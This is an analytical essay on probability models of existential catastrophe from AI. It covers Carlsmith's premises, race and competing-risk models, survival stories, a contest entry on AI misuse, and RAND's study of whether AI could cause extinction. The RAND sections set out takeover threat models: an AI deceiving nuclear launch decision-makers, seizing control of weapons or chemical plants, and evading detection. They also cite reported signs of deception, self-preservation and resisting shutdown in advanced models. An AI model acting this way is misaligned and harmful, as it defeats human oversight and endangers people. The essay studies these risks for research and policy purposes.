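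The judges' own answers ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The Future Fund, a grantmaker that has since closed, had asked a nearly identical question in an earlier competition. Its own answer was 15%, and it set prize thresholds at 7% and 35%.

The wording excludes a pandemic unrelated to AI and a dictator who uses obedient AI systems. It does not require a single rogue machine, since humanity could also lose control over a whole ecosystem of AGIs, as Schukraft told a potential entrant.

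Assuming that AGI arrives sets Carlsmith's first premise to 100%, which gives 7.9% if AGI and APS systems can be treated as equivalent. Like the AGI questions in the tournament's follow-up survey, this assumption also excludes futures in which a war or pandemic comes first. Other catastrophes can then pre-empt an AI catastrophe only between the arrival of AGI and the moment when humanity would have lost control. The length of that interval is unclear because the contest set a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe.

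### Three outcomes in a race

One entrant, who had taught people to build models in health economics, thought researchers on AI risk spent too much effort on parameters and too little on structure. Parameters are the numbers in a model, such as the 40% for the third premise. Structure is the choice of what to include and how the parts affect each other. Carlsmith's structure includes only AI, which causes a catastrophe if every premise is true. The entrant wanted to model which event would come first, because a catastrophe does not happen if humanity has already been destroyed or people have already made AI safe.

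The resulting model has three competing outcomes. Out-of-control AI happens through Carlsmith's steps, with some time passing between them. Alignment means a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. "Unrelated catastrophe" combines extinction from other causes, based on Ord's estimates, with permanent totalitarian rule, based on a 2008 estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan. It also includes people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate everyone. Although this involves AI, the modeller put it here because the contest question excluded it from the AI total.

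The model starts counting these dangers at different times. Totalitarianism can occur from the present day, because a regime might take over the world and still allow AI development. Other extinction risks count only after AI exists, because the model assumes that AGI arrives. The model checks for deliberate misuse just once, at the point where AI would cause a catastrophe.

The modeller took most of the inputs from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Their answers implied a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if AI is invented, including 9.7% from out-of-control AI. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on the elicitation method, and the median date for alignment was 2060.

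The modeller then ran thousands of simulations, each drawing dates at random from the survey answers to find which event came first. The probabilities of the steps stayed fixed at their average values, so any change in the result would come from the new structure. Adding the competing catastrophes lowered the risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. This is a fall of 3.1 percentage points, or 32%, though the essay at one point calls it an "increase" of about 30%.

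To see how random dates can have such an effect, suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070. Alignment comes first in three of the nine possible pairs of dates, so a risk of 9.8% would fall by a third to 6.5%, close to what the modeller found. A calculation that uses only the median dates would miss this reduction, because the median date for alignment is five years after the median date for the catastrophe.

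### Competing risks at constant rates

The race model combines two reasons an AI catastrophe might not happen: people may solve alignment first, or another catastrophe may strike first. Statistical methods for competing risks show how large the second effect should be.

Let a be the yearly rate of AI catastrophe and b the yearly rate of all other existential catastrophes, both constant. The chance that neither has struck by year t is exp(−(a+b)t). In the next short interval, AI strikes first with a probability equal to that chance, times a, times the length of the interval. Adding up all the intervals until year T gives

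P(AI strikes first, by year T) = a/(a+b) × (1 − exp(−(a+b)T))

The part in brackets is the chance of any catastrophe by year T, and a/(a+b) is AI's share of it.

In the earlier example of a 10% risk from AI and 7% from everything else over a century, a is about 0.105% a year and b about 0.073%. AI's share of the 16.3% total is 59.2%, which gives the same 9.65% as before. Competition from the other dangers lowers the risk from AI by only about a third of a percentage point over a century, but by far more over longer periods.

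| Period | AI catastrophe with no rivals | AI catastrophe strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 9.65% |
| 500 years | 41% | 35% |
| 1,000 years | 65% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 59% |

A constant rate over a thousand years is implausible, and the danger from AI is probably concentrated in the decades after people build it. If so, other catastrophes have even less time to come first than the formula implies. The table still shows why a deadline matters so much. Pre-emption is a small correction to estimates of risk by 2100, but it could determine the answer to a question with no end date.

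### How much of the fall comes from other catastrophes

If the non-AI risks in Ord's table are independent, they combine to about 8.7% over a century. If every AI catastrophe in the race came a hundred years after the invention of AI, other extinction risks would pre-empt 8.7% of them, lowering the 9.8% by about 0.85 percentage points. With a more plausible delay of thirty years, the reduction would be less than 0.3 percentage points. The race allows totalitarianism to occur from an earlier date, but the modeller thought the published estimates for it looked very low.

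On Ord's figures, most of the 3.1 points must come from alignment arriving first. This is hard to reconcile with the modeller's remark that "quite a lot" of the lost probability had gone to other bad outcomes, such as nuclear war. The explanation may be that the race has no fixed end, so other catastrophes also occur in futures where AI would never have caused one. These would make unrelated catastrophes more common in the results without lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe. Running the model without alignment in the race would show how much of the 3.1 points comes from alignment arriving first.

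The survey answers provide another rough check. About 20% of respondents expected alignment strictly before catastrophe. If the model kept each person's two dates together and weighted everyone equally, alignment would prevent about a fifth of the catastrophes, leaving 7.8%. Other catastrophes and near ties could explain part of the gap between 7.8% and 6.7%, and pairing one person's catastrophe date with someone else's alignment date may explain another part. People who expect fast progress probably give early dates for both, and drawing the dates separately at random would remove that correlation.

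A bigger problem is that the model may subtract the chance of solving alignment twice. Respondents who gave a 9.7% chance of an out-of-control catastrophe had presumably considered that researchers might solve alignment in time. If so, their estimate already included that chance, and the race subtracted it again. The modeller tried to avoid this by using the steps for the case where alignment is trivially easy and the separate runner for the case where it is hard but possible. But this works only if the respondents separated the two cases in the same way, and the modeller conceded that some of the questions were ambiguous. The race is good evidence that medians can hide the chance of alignment coming first, but weaker evidence that the risk is a third lower than people thought.

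### Earlier and later AI

The modeller also tested two extreme dates for AI's invention, 2024 and 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI, because it left more time to solve alignment. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, though the modeller doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support this number. If the total gain of 4.6 points over 46 years came entirely from halving AI risk, that risk would be about 9% for AI in 2024 and 4.6% for AI in 2070. The 9% is close to the 9.8% without a race, as expected if early AI leaves little time for other events to happen first.

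By 2026, forecasts of AGI around 2030 had become common. On those forecasts, AGI arrives near the early end of the modeller's range, so the risk is closer to 9% than to 4.6%. Another catastrophe is also very unlikely to happen first. At 7% a century, the chance of one is about 0.7% a decade, so if an AI catastrophe were due within ten years, pre-emption would remove at most 0.07 percentage points from a 10% risk. The product of Carlsmith's own premises also rises, to 7.5% for anyone who now gives the first premise 95%.

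This analysis assumes that changing when advanced AI arrives would not change when alignment is solved. But researchers may need advanced systems to experiment on before they can learn how to align them, and those systems may do much of the research. The alignment date would then depend on when AI arrives, and speeding up or delaying AI would affect which comes first less than the model suggests. The modeller also raised the related possibility that alignment is limited by money or expertise rather than time. In that case, a model based on dates could lead readers to a confident but wrong answer to a question that Carlsmith's simpler model leaves open.

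The modeller listed other weaknesses. Alignment happens all at once in the model, though it might come in stages. The model also leaves out how governments might change their research spending in response to danger. Some respondents gave no date for alignment, which the modeller took to mean they thought it impossible. In a rougher version, people could also win by inventing a reliable test for misalignment before handing power to AI systems. This removed a large part of the risk, and the modeller guessed that a convincing multi-step account of alignment might halve it again.

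### Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates instead varied the parameters, replacing the single probability for each of the six steps with a range of plausible values and examining the spread of the resulting products. This lowered the typical estimate of the risk. The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations.

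An interactive version of Carlsmith's model, built in the modelling program Analytica, shows the same thing. Users can enter their own six probabilities or use those of his report's expert reviewers, whose median product was 9.15%. They can also widen the uncertainty around each probability. Doing this to Carlsmith's numbers lowers the median product from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

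For example, suppose a model has two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, which you consider equally plausible. Each step averages 50%. The product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, depending on which values are right. Its median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. The probability of catastrophe is the mean, so greater uncertainty about the inputs is not a reason to think catastrophe is less likely.

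The spread still suggests that most of the risk lies in a minority of very dangerous possible worlds. Bates concluded that the best early sign of which kind of world we live in is whether the problem turns out to be easy. The example also depends on the two steps being independent. If the same fact about the world makes both probabilities 10% or both 90%, the product is 1% or 81% and the mean rises to 41%. The Analytica version leaves out such correlations, although its creators acknowledged that the steps are probably correlated.

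Uncertainty about dates is different because it can change the mean. If the median dates have alignment solved five years too late, a spread of dates gives it some chance of being solved in time. Unlike the drop from 5% to 0.75%, the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is therefore not an illusion, but it is only as reliable as the dates and the assumption that respondents had not already accounted for alignment.

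The Analytica version does not include competing catastrophes. Participants at a workshop on it also found that the model's focus on power-seeking systems made survival appear to depend only on avoiding a takeover, although rapid technological and social change might lead to catastrophe without such a system. They also noted that even if alignment is hard, some developers might build safe systems and use them to defend against misaligned ones, so a forecaster has to average the probability of the fourth premise over very different scenarios.

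### Do multiplied steps make catastrophe look unlikely?

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, in that six things must all go wrong for an existential catastrophe to occur. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, objected to this structure. He thought it more accurate to treat catastrophe as the default and ask how many things must go right to prevent it. He gave no probabilities, but if six independent steps were needed, each with an 80% chance of success, humanity would survive only 26% of the time.

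A person with consistent beliefs would get the same answer in either direction, because each premise can be restated as its opposite. But people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can get a risk of at most 53% from six premises, but up to 81% from two. Small differences also build up over many steps. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by a tenth of its value increases his total from 5.1% to 8.3%.

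Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warned that people judging a later premise may fail to imagine a world where the earlier ones have come true. To judge his fifth premise, for example, a reader must picture AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. He also accepted that the conclusion can be true when a premise is false, as when someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives a lower bound. In an appendix he restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well, but he noted that merging steps can hide how many separate things a forecast depends on. Jenner thinks models like this one tend to push estimates down, although a careful person who knows about the danger can still get reasonable results.

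The race does not correct this bias, because it adds two ways for other catastrophes to prevent an AI catastrophe and no way for them to make one more likely. But a crisis that humanity survives can raise the risk from AI, and this effect can easily outweigh pre-emption. In the earlier example of an international crisis, a forecaster who assumed a calm world understated the AI risk by 1.1 percentage points, about three times the reduction from pre-emption by all other catastrophes over a century.

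### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper from 2025, ask how humanity might escape instead of how AI might destroy it. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment, in which powerful AI systems have goals that stop them destroying us.
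- Oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

In a commentary, Vredenburgh observes that debates usually assume survival and look for routes to disaster, whereas Cappelen and colleagues do the reverse. Their arithmetic still resembles Carlsmith's. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers of protection fail, so they multiply the chance that each layer fails given that the previous ones have. If each layer has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 6.25%. A strong optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%.

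Cappelen and colleagues think a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to bring the risk down to 5%. But someone already fairly optimistic about all four layers will not find this demanding.

They briefly explain that a modeller can add other catastrophes by subtracting the chance that something else destroys humanity from the total chance of destruction, and also removing it from the survival stories. Without the second step, subtracting 7% from 6.25% would leave a negative risk from AI. If the 7 points come out of the survival stories, total destruction rises to 13.25%, and subtracting the 7 leaves AI at 6.25%. This is consistent, but it assumes that other catastrophes strike only in futures where AI would have spared humanity, which rules out pre-emption.

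That assumption would be harmless over a century, but Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. At a constant risk of 7% a century, something other than AI would have an 89% chance of destroying humanity within three thousand years. Few people expect the risk to stay that high for so long, and it might fall steeply if humanity learned to manage its technologies. But over such a period, a modeller has to include other catastrophes from the start, because they might greatly reduce the chance that AI destroys humanity without making humanity any safer.

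Cappelen and colleagues also let the reader decide whether to blame AI when a weak AI system gives a powerful terrorist group the last bit of help it needs to destroy humanity. As with other attribution rules, the choice changes AI's share of the total but not the total.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replied that the four layers depend on each other more than an even 50% suggests. People will probably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and this works only if the overseers are aligned. Suppose that half of the possible methods of oversight are of this kind. If alignment fails, those methods fail with it, and the chance that oversight succeeds drops from 50% to 25%. The risk becomes

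0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

The rise from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%, though Grossi calls it roughly 33%. He then considers a third kind of oversight, which consists of banning the research, so it fails if the ban fails. If the three kinds are equally likely, oversight succeeds one time in six when alignment and the ban have both failed, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

The formula already handles dependence, as Grossi acknowledges, because each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. His reply therefore applies only to someone who wrote down 50% without fully imagining those failures, which is the mistake Carlsmith warned about. The new numbers are also somewhat arbitrary. If only one in ten oversight methods relied on aligned AI, oversight's chance of success would drop to 45%, and the risk would be 6.9%.

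Grossi's other examples are harder to accommodate because an attempt at one layer damages a later one. A ban might also slow safety research. If somebody built a powerful system anyway, overseers would have outdated tools, and the system might see the people who had tried to stop its creation as a threat. He also doubts that anyone can account for survival stories nobody has thought of. One unknown story with a 50% chance of coming true would halve the risk to 3.1%, and four would cut it to 0.4%.

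Another catastrophe can weaken several layers at once. A war between great powers would make a worldwide ban harder to agree on and oversight harder to carry out. If it lowered each of those two layers' chance of success from 50% to 30%, the risk from AI would rise from 6.25% to 12.25%, even if the war was not itself an existential catastrophe. Neither Cappelen and colleagues nor Grossi includes a case like this.

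## A contest model that counts AI catastrophes without loss of control

In the race model, a dictator who deliberately uses AI to subjugate everyone counts as an "unrelated catastrophe". The May 2023 paper *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, another entry to the same contest, counts such cases separately. It estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, there is about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and about another 6% chance of one that AGI causes in some other way.

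| Given AGI by 2070 | With loss of control | Without loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Some sums are off by a tenth because of rounding. "Unrecoverable" here means existential, and the entrants count a worldwide dystopia as unrecoverable if it has less than a 50% chance of recovery within a thousand years. They concluded that Open Philanthropy should look beyond power-seeking misaligned AI and fund work on nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more severe.

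### Where the entrants draw the lines

The entrants count a catastrophe as loss of control if humans could not limit, redirect or stop an AI agent's actions. The other AI catastrophes involve "malintent or misuse of an AI system controlled by humanity". The entrants give the following examples of each kind.

| Catastrophe | Category |
|---|---|
| A misaligned system seeks power over humanity | Loss of control |
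| Automated military systems escalate a conflict by mistake | Loss of control |
| A misaligned system damages public reasoning, which leads to nuclear war | Loss of control |
| A state uses AI to build up weapons and escalates on purpose | AI without loss of control |
| People use an AI system they control to engineer a pandemic | AI without loss of control |
| A small group uses AI to hold power permanently | AI without loss of control |
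| A nuclear war or pandemic in which AGI plays no part | Outside the model |

A nuclear war can therefore belong to any of three categories, depending on what started it. If loss of control is one of several causes, it takes precedence, as in the third row. The entrants treat the categories as mutually exclusive for simplicity, though they acknowledge that real cases may be a complicated mix.

One of their examples fits its category badly. They classify the erosion of human values as an AI catastrophe without loss of control, although they describe it as competitive pressure "overwhelming humanity's ability to steer the future", which could happen without anyone misusing AI. They classify a similar story, in which automated companies gradually come to run the economy for ends nobody chose, as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats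 loss of control as a matter of degree. On that view, a model with only two categories needs a cutoff, and moving it would reclassify some of these cases.

The line between an AI catastrophe and an ordinary nuclear war is even harder to apply. The entrants cite a 2019 estimate by Rodriguez of a 0.38% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with an 11% chance that an exchange causes a severe nuclear winter. Over fifty years, this gives about a 2.1% chance of a severe nuclear winter. They expect AI to raise these figures considerably but do not say by how much. If AI doubled the yearly chance of an exchange, the fifty-year chance of a severe nuclear winter would be 4.1%. AI would be responsible for 2.0 percentage points of this, but nobody could tell which individual wars would have happened without it. A forecaster who called every war between states with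 AI-assisted militaries "AI-exacerbated" would attribute all 4.1 points to AI, about twice the amount by which removing AI would reduce the risk.

### From Metaculus forecasts to 26%

The entrants start from the Ragnarök questions on Metaculus. In their summary of the forecasts in May 2023, AI accounted for nearly half of global catastrophes, nuclear war and biological risks accounted for most of the rest, and AI catastrophes were "far more unrecoverable" than the others. The entrants do not test these forecasts in their own model.

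The chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 stood at 38%, and AI's share at 46%. Multiplying these gives 17%. To get the chance given AGI by 2070, the entrants divided by 65%, their lower bound for the chance that AGI arrives by then:

17% / 65% ≈ 26%

This assumes that AI cannot cause a catastrophe by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070. If the chance without AGI by 2070 were 5%, the result would be 23.5%. The lower bound matters more, because the result is only 19% with a 90% chance of AGI by 2070.

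A larger problem is what the 17% includes, because Metaculus forecasters may have counted AI-enabled pandemics under biotechnology. The entrants then assign about two-thirds of the 26% to catastrophes without loss of control, including these pandemics. In the extreme case where forecasters counted only loss of control as AI, all 26% would be loss of control. Given the entrants' own view of how often such catastrophes are unrecoverable, the existential risk from loss of control would then be 16%, not 5.7%, and the risk from everything else would be added to that.

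The 10% death toll also excludes some of the entrants' own examples. A permanent dictatorship or a slow loss of worthwhile values might kill very few people, so it would not appear in the Metaculus forecasts. The entrants' arithmetic has no separate term for it either.

The forecasts have also changed a great deal. With the 2026 figures of 35% for any catastrophe and 25% for AI's share, the same calculation gives 13.5% instead of 26%, and the two existential risks fall to about 3.0% and 3.1%.

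### Sixteen kinds of future

The entrants next divide the AGI catastrophes into sixteen kinds, using four factors:

- Competition is intense if AI companies or states follow a "win at all costs" strategy for more than a year. Otherwise it is mild.
- The takeoff, in which AI advances from human level to far beyond it, is fast or slow.
- One superintelligent system dominates the world, or there are several.
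- The AI is aligned or misaligned.

Each factor's probability depends on the earlier factors. For example, the entrants give intense competition 60%, a slow takeoff 50% if competition is intense, several systems 70% given both, and misalignment 65% given all three. The product, 13.7%, is the share of AGI catastrophes in which all four conditions hold. Misaligned AI is present in 64% of catastrophes overall. The listed probabilities do not quite reproduce all the published totals. They imply a single dominant system in 50% of catastrophes, but the entrants report 54%.

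For each kind of future, the entrants then guess how often the catastrophe involves loss of control. Their guesses range from 1%, for a single aligned system after a slow takeoff under mild competition, to 70%, for several misaligned systems after a fast takeoff under intense competition. When the sixteen guesses are weighted by how common each kind of future is, 35% of catastrophes involve loss of control and 65% do not.

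This structure lets conditions such as competition affect several dangers at once, which Carlsmith's chain of premises does not do explicitly. But because the entrants fixed the total at 26%, more intense competition can only change how that total is divided among the dangers. They acknowledge that in reality intense competition, a fast takeoff and misalignment might all make a catastrophe more likely.

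The tree may also use the wrong probabilities. All its branches assume that an AGI catastrophe happens, but the reasons given for the 60% are about whether states and companies will compete intensely, whether or not there is a catastrophe. If intense competition makes a catastrophe twice as likely, a 60% chance of such competition overall becomes 75% among futures with a catastrophe. The probability of misalignment would need the same correction. Both changes would increase the share of catastrophes that involve loss of control. If that share were 50% and nothing else changed, the existential risks would be 8.2% with loss of control and 4.6% without, so they would no longer be so close.

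### Recoverability as a weight

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines recoverability as the probability of avoiding every existential outcome once a catastrophe has happened. A component of existential risk is then

P(catastrophe) × (1 − recoverability)

The second factor is a weight. The entrants estimated it separately for each kind of future, and their averages work out at 63% with loss of control and 35% without:

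9.1% × 63% ≈ 5.7%

16.9% × 35% ≈ 6.0%

In the model, catastrophes with loss of control are about half as common as those without it but nearly twice as likely to be unrecoverable, so the two kinds pose almost equal existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the formula is only an accounting identity. To say that a catastrophe led to an existential outcome, a modeller must also explain how it contributed. The entrants count existential outcomes over the next thousand years, which is long enough for a society to recover from a pandemic and then collapse for an unrelated reason.

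The weight for loss of control never exceeds 80% in their model, and they maintain that a figure above 95% would not change the main conclusion. A weight of 95% throughout gives a risk of 8.6% with loss of control and 6.0% without, so they are right that the second risk would remain substantial. The weight for catastrophes without loss of control is easier to dispute. They set its minimum at 20% because they thought pandemics and nuclear wars made worse by AI could be devastating, and its maximum at 55% because they expected people who still controlled a misaligned system to have some means of limiting the damage.

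Such weights can be checked by comparing forecasts of a catastrophe with forecasts of extinction from it. In an example from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a forecaster gives 5% to a pandemic and 5% to extinction by pandemic, which implies that every pandemic would kill everyone. The median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters imply that about 1% of catastrophes from engineered pathogens and 2% of nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction. Including unrecoverable collapse might double those numbers, if Ord's working assumption that collapse and direct extinction contribute about equally is right. Even a weight of 4% would lower the risk without loss of control from 6.0% to 0.7%. A 4% weight is probably too low for the whole category, which includes permanent dictatorships, but the drop shows how much the entrants' conclusion depends on their pessimism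 about recovery.

The entrants are pessimistic mainly because AGI could help an attacker make pathogens that spread widely, kill most victims and resist treatment. They think attackers would gain more from AI than defenders would. They also believe losing 95% of the population would be enough for civilisation to collapse, because the remaining fossil fuels are hard to extract without heavy machinery. But 5% of today's population is about 400 million people, who would inherit much machinery, metal and written knowledge. Collapse is possible after such losses, but the entrants do not explain why it would be permanent.

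The entrants say their total of 11.7% compares well with other estimates. One is 12%, which they get from Metaculus by multiplying a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by a 68% chance that it kills at least 95% of humanity. Unlike their total, the 12% does not assume AGI by 2070. Dividing it by 65%, as the entrants did earlier, gives about 18%. They also cite Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% for misaligned power-seeking AI alone, a scenario they put below 5%. If the 10% arises only in futures with AGI, the same division raises it to 15%, more than their total for all kinds of AGI catastrophe.

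### Moving AI-enabled pandemics to the biological category

The entrants do not say how much of the 6.0% comes from pandemics. If it were 40%, or 2.4 percentage points, and pandemics were counted as biological whenever a pathogen causes the deaths, the AI risk without loss of control would fall to 3.6%, well below the 5.7% for loss of control. Moving just over a twentieth of the 6.0% would be enough to make loss of control the larger AI risk.

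The same rule can change which danger seems most important overall. Take 100 global catastrophes, of which 46 are due to AI, as on Metaculus in May 2023. The entrants' split puts about 30 of these in the group without loss of control. Suppose also that 25 of the 100 are biological and that 10% of those are unrecoverable. The last two figures are assumptions for illustration. Moving 40% of the 30 then has this effect:

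| Per 100 global catastrophes | AI before | Biological before | AI after | Biological after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 46 | 25 | 34 | 37 |
| Unrecoverable catastrophes | 20.7 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 6.7 |
| Share that are unrecoverable | 45% | 10% | 48% | 18% |

Biological risk becomes the most common cause of catastrophe, but AI remains well ahead as a cause of existential catastrophe, and the total number of unrecoverable catastrophes is still 23.2. With these numbers, pandemics would have to make up more than a third of the group without loss of control to change the ranking for all catastrophes, and about 86% to change the ranking for existential ones. Weighting by recoverability makes AI's lead less sensitive to the attribution rule because catastrophes with loss of control, which stay under AI, have the highest weight.

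In the last row, the move makes both categories look harder to recover from, because the AI-enabled pandemics were easier to recover from than the average AI catastrophe but harder than the average biological one. The entrants' reading of Metaculus, that AI catastrophes are much harder to recover from than others, still holds in this example, but the ratio of the AI share to the biological share falls from 4.5 to 2.7.

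### The commenter's objections and the entrants' doubts

A commenter named David questioned the recommendation on pandemics. He thought that unless humans lost control of AI, a pandemic made with its help would need much the same defences as any other, such as early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production. The entrants replied that AI might create highly novel strains and speed up their development, though they were unsure how. David answered that it was unclear how an AI below superhuman level could do the scariest things people had proposed. If he is right, these pandemics may still be more frequent, but the weight of at least 20% is hard to justify.

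David also told the entrants that Open Philanthropy already worked on the overlap between AI and biology, both through its general biosecurity grants and directly through several of its employees. The entrants had searched its grants database in May and found nothing. On nuclear weapons, he thought everyone already agreed that AI should be kept away from them, so there was little more to say. But a government could still break that agreement in a crisis, and one of the entrants' proposals, moving away from launching missiles on warning of an attack, would also help against false alarms unrelated to AI.

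David's last objection was that the entrants had ignored the use of AI in cyberattacks, and they conceded that they had not thought about it. The 26% total comes from Metaculus rather than from adding up separate risks, so the omission would make it too low only if the forecasters had overlooked cyberattacks too. Otherwise, adding cyberattacks would only take some of the 26% from the other categories.

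The entrants described many of their inputs as best guesses and said they had not had time to test their claims rigorously. They took the 26% figure from Metaculus because they had no time to model it. They said a different figure would scale every result equally and leave their recommendation unchanged, but this is true only if the new figure covers the same mix of catastrophes.

The entrants also warned that using probability distributions instead of single numbers might overturn their conclusion. As with Carlsmith's model, spreading each guess around the same average would change the expected risks only if the inputs were correlated. For instance, if loss of control is more common than they guessed, it might also be harder to recover from. In reply to David, they said they could have done better by speaking to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work.

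## RAND's study of the means by which AI could cause extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI system could use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human. Tables of risks usually list these three hazards alongside AI.

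Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction, even a permanent one.

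One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but a scenario that the team could neither confirm nor rule out does not refute it, so the hypothesis surviving the test is weak evidence of safety. The team also gave no probability of its own, because Vermeer doubts that forecasts of extinction from AI are of much use to policymakers.

### Findings for each hazard

| Means | Could an AI cause extinction with it? | Main obstacle |
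|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The team found no plausible way | Some people would survive a war that used every warhead |
| Pathogens | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive the first wave |
| Geoengineering | Physically possible, but AI's part in it is unclear | The work is vast and hard to hide |

The world's nine nuclear powers have over 12,000 warheads. According to Vermeer, firing all of them would still put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and would leave some farmland free of fallout. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, lists three ways an AI might bring about such a war. A government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control without permission. The team dismissed these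 as routes to extinction because the weapons are not destructive enough, whether or not an AI could get them fired.

Like the critics of Ord's pandemic estimate, Vermeer thinks humanity could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. He still considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but an AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The RAND team could not determine whether this was a likely risk.

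The team considered geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. They concluded that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But much more potent greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them would make the planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might falsify their hypothesis, though they could not say what an AI would contribute to it.

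RAND's conclusions do not follow the order of hazards in the usual tables of risk estimates. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change the same 0.1%, yet RAND's team reached nearly opposite conclusions about them. Ord's figure for climate change mostly covers unintended warming, whereas RAND's scenario involves an actor trying to make the Earth uninhabitable. A modeller therefore cannot estimate how useful a hazard would be to a hostile AI by scaling up the standalone estimate for that hazard.

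The team tested each means separately but accepted that a capable adversary might combine them, and then no single one would have to kill everyone. They also thought the survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points weaken the reassuring finding on nuclear weapons, which applies only to a nuclear war by itself.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail unless the AI had four things:

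- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough.

The third is easy to overlook. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably stop working before it could pursue the survivors. An AI that foresaw this might not begin the attack, but one that did not foresee it, or did not care, could still kill most of humanity.

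The objective could arise from misalignment, or a person could give it to an AI. The study's findings are about what an AI could do, so they apply in both cases, and a forecaster cannot use them to divide the risk between misalignment and misuse. Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That seems right while people can still notice and stop a dangerous project, but less certain once they cannot. An AI that had already escaped human control might ruin the climate as a side effect of its industry, without needing to hide what it was doing.

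The list suggests what to watch for. Outsiders can see whether governments and companies are connecting AI to weapons or factories much more easily than they can detect an AI's objectives or deception. They can also follow progress in robotics, which would reduce an AI's dependence on human maintainers. A separate RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

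RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models. It also finds that there is no consensus on which signs are best and that independent evaluators have done little checking. In September 2026 Axios reported that AI would still have to improve greatly at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control of it. It also reported that some agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. These behaviours are signs of progress towards the second and fourth capabilities but give little evidence about the third.

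### When one row is the means of another

If a misaligned AI kills people with a pathogen, the AI and pandemic rows of a risk table overlap, and a defence against pandemics also lowers AI risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and 40% of it, or 4 percentage points, comes from AI using pathogens. Pathogens pose a further 3% risk without a misaligned AI, and no future counts towards both the AI risk and this further risk. A new defence then stops half of all attempts to use pathogens, whether or not a misaligned AI is involved.

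| Row that includes AI's use of pathogens | AI risk | Pandemic risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 10% → 8% | 3% → 1.5% | 13% → 9.5% |
| Pandemics only | 6% → 6% | 7% → 3.5% | 13% → 9.5% |
| Both | 10% → 8% | 7% → 3.5% | 17% → 11.5% |

The true gain from the defence is 3.5 points. A health ministry that followed the first rule and looked only at its own row would see a gain of 1.5 points, less than half the true figure, and might reject the defence. Under the third rule, which the tournament's wording seems to allow, the gain would appear to be 5.5 points because the rule counts the AI cases twice.

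Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping chemicals and better pandemic surveillance because, he argues, these lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI is the cause. Funders can therefore see some value in these measures without settling the dispute about AI.

### Would a capable AI switch to another means?

The example assumes that an AI whose pathogen attack fails gives up. A capable one might try something else, or see the defence coming and choose another weapon from the start. Let s be the chance that an AI stopped in this way succeeds by another route. The defence stops attempts worth 2 percentage points, so

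AI risk after the defence = 8% + 2% × s

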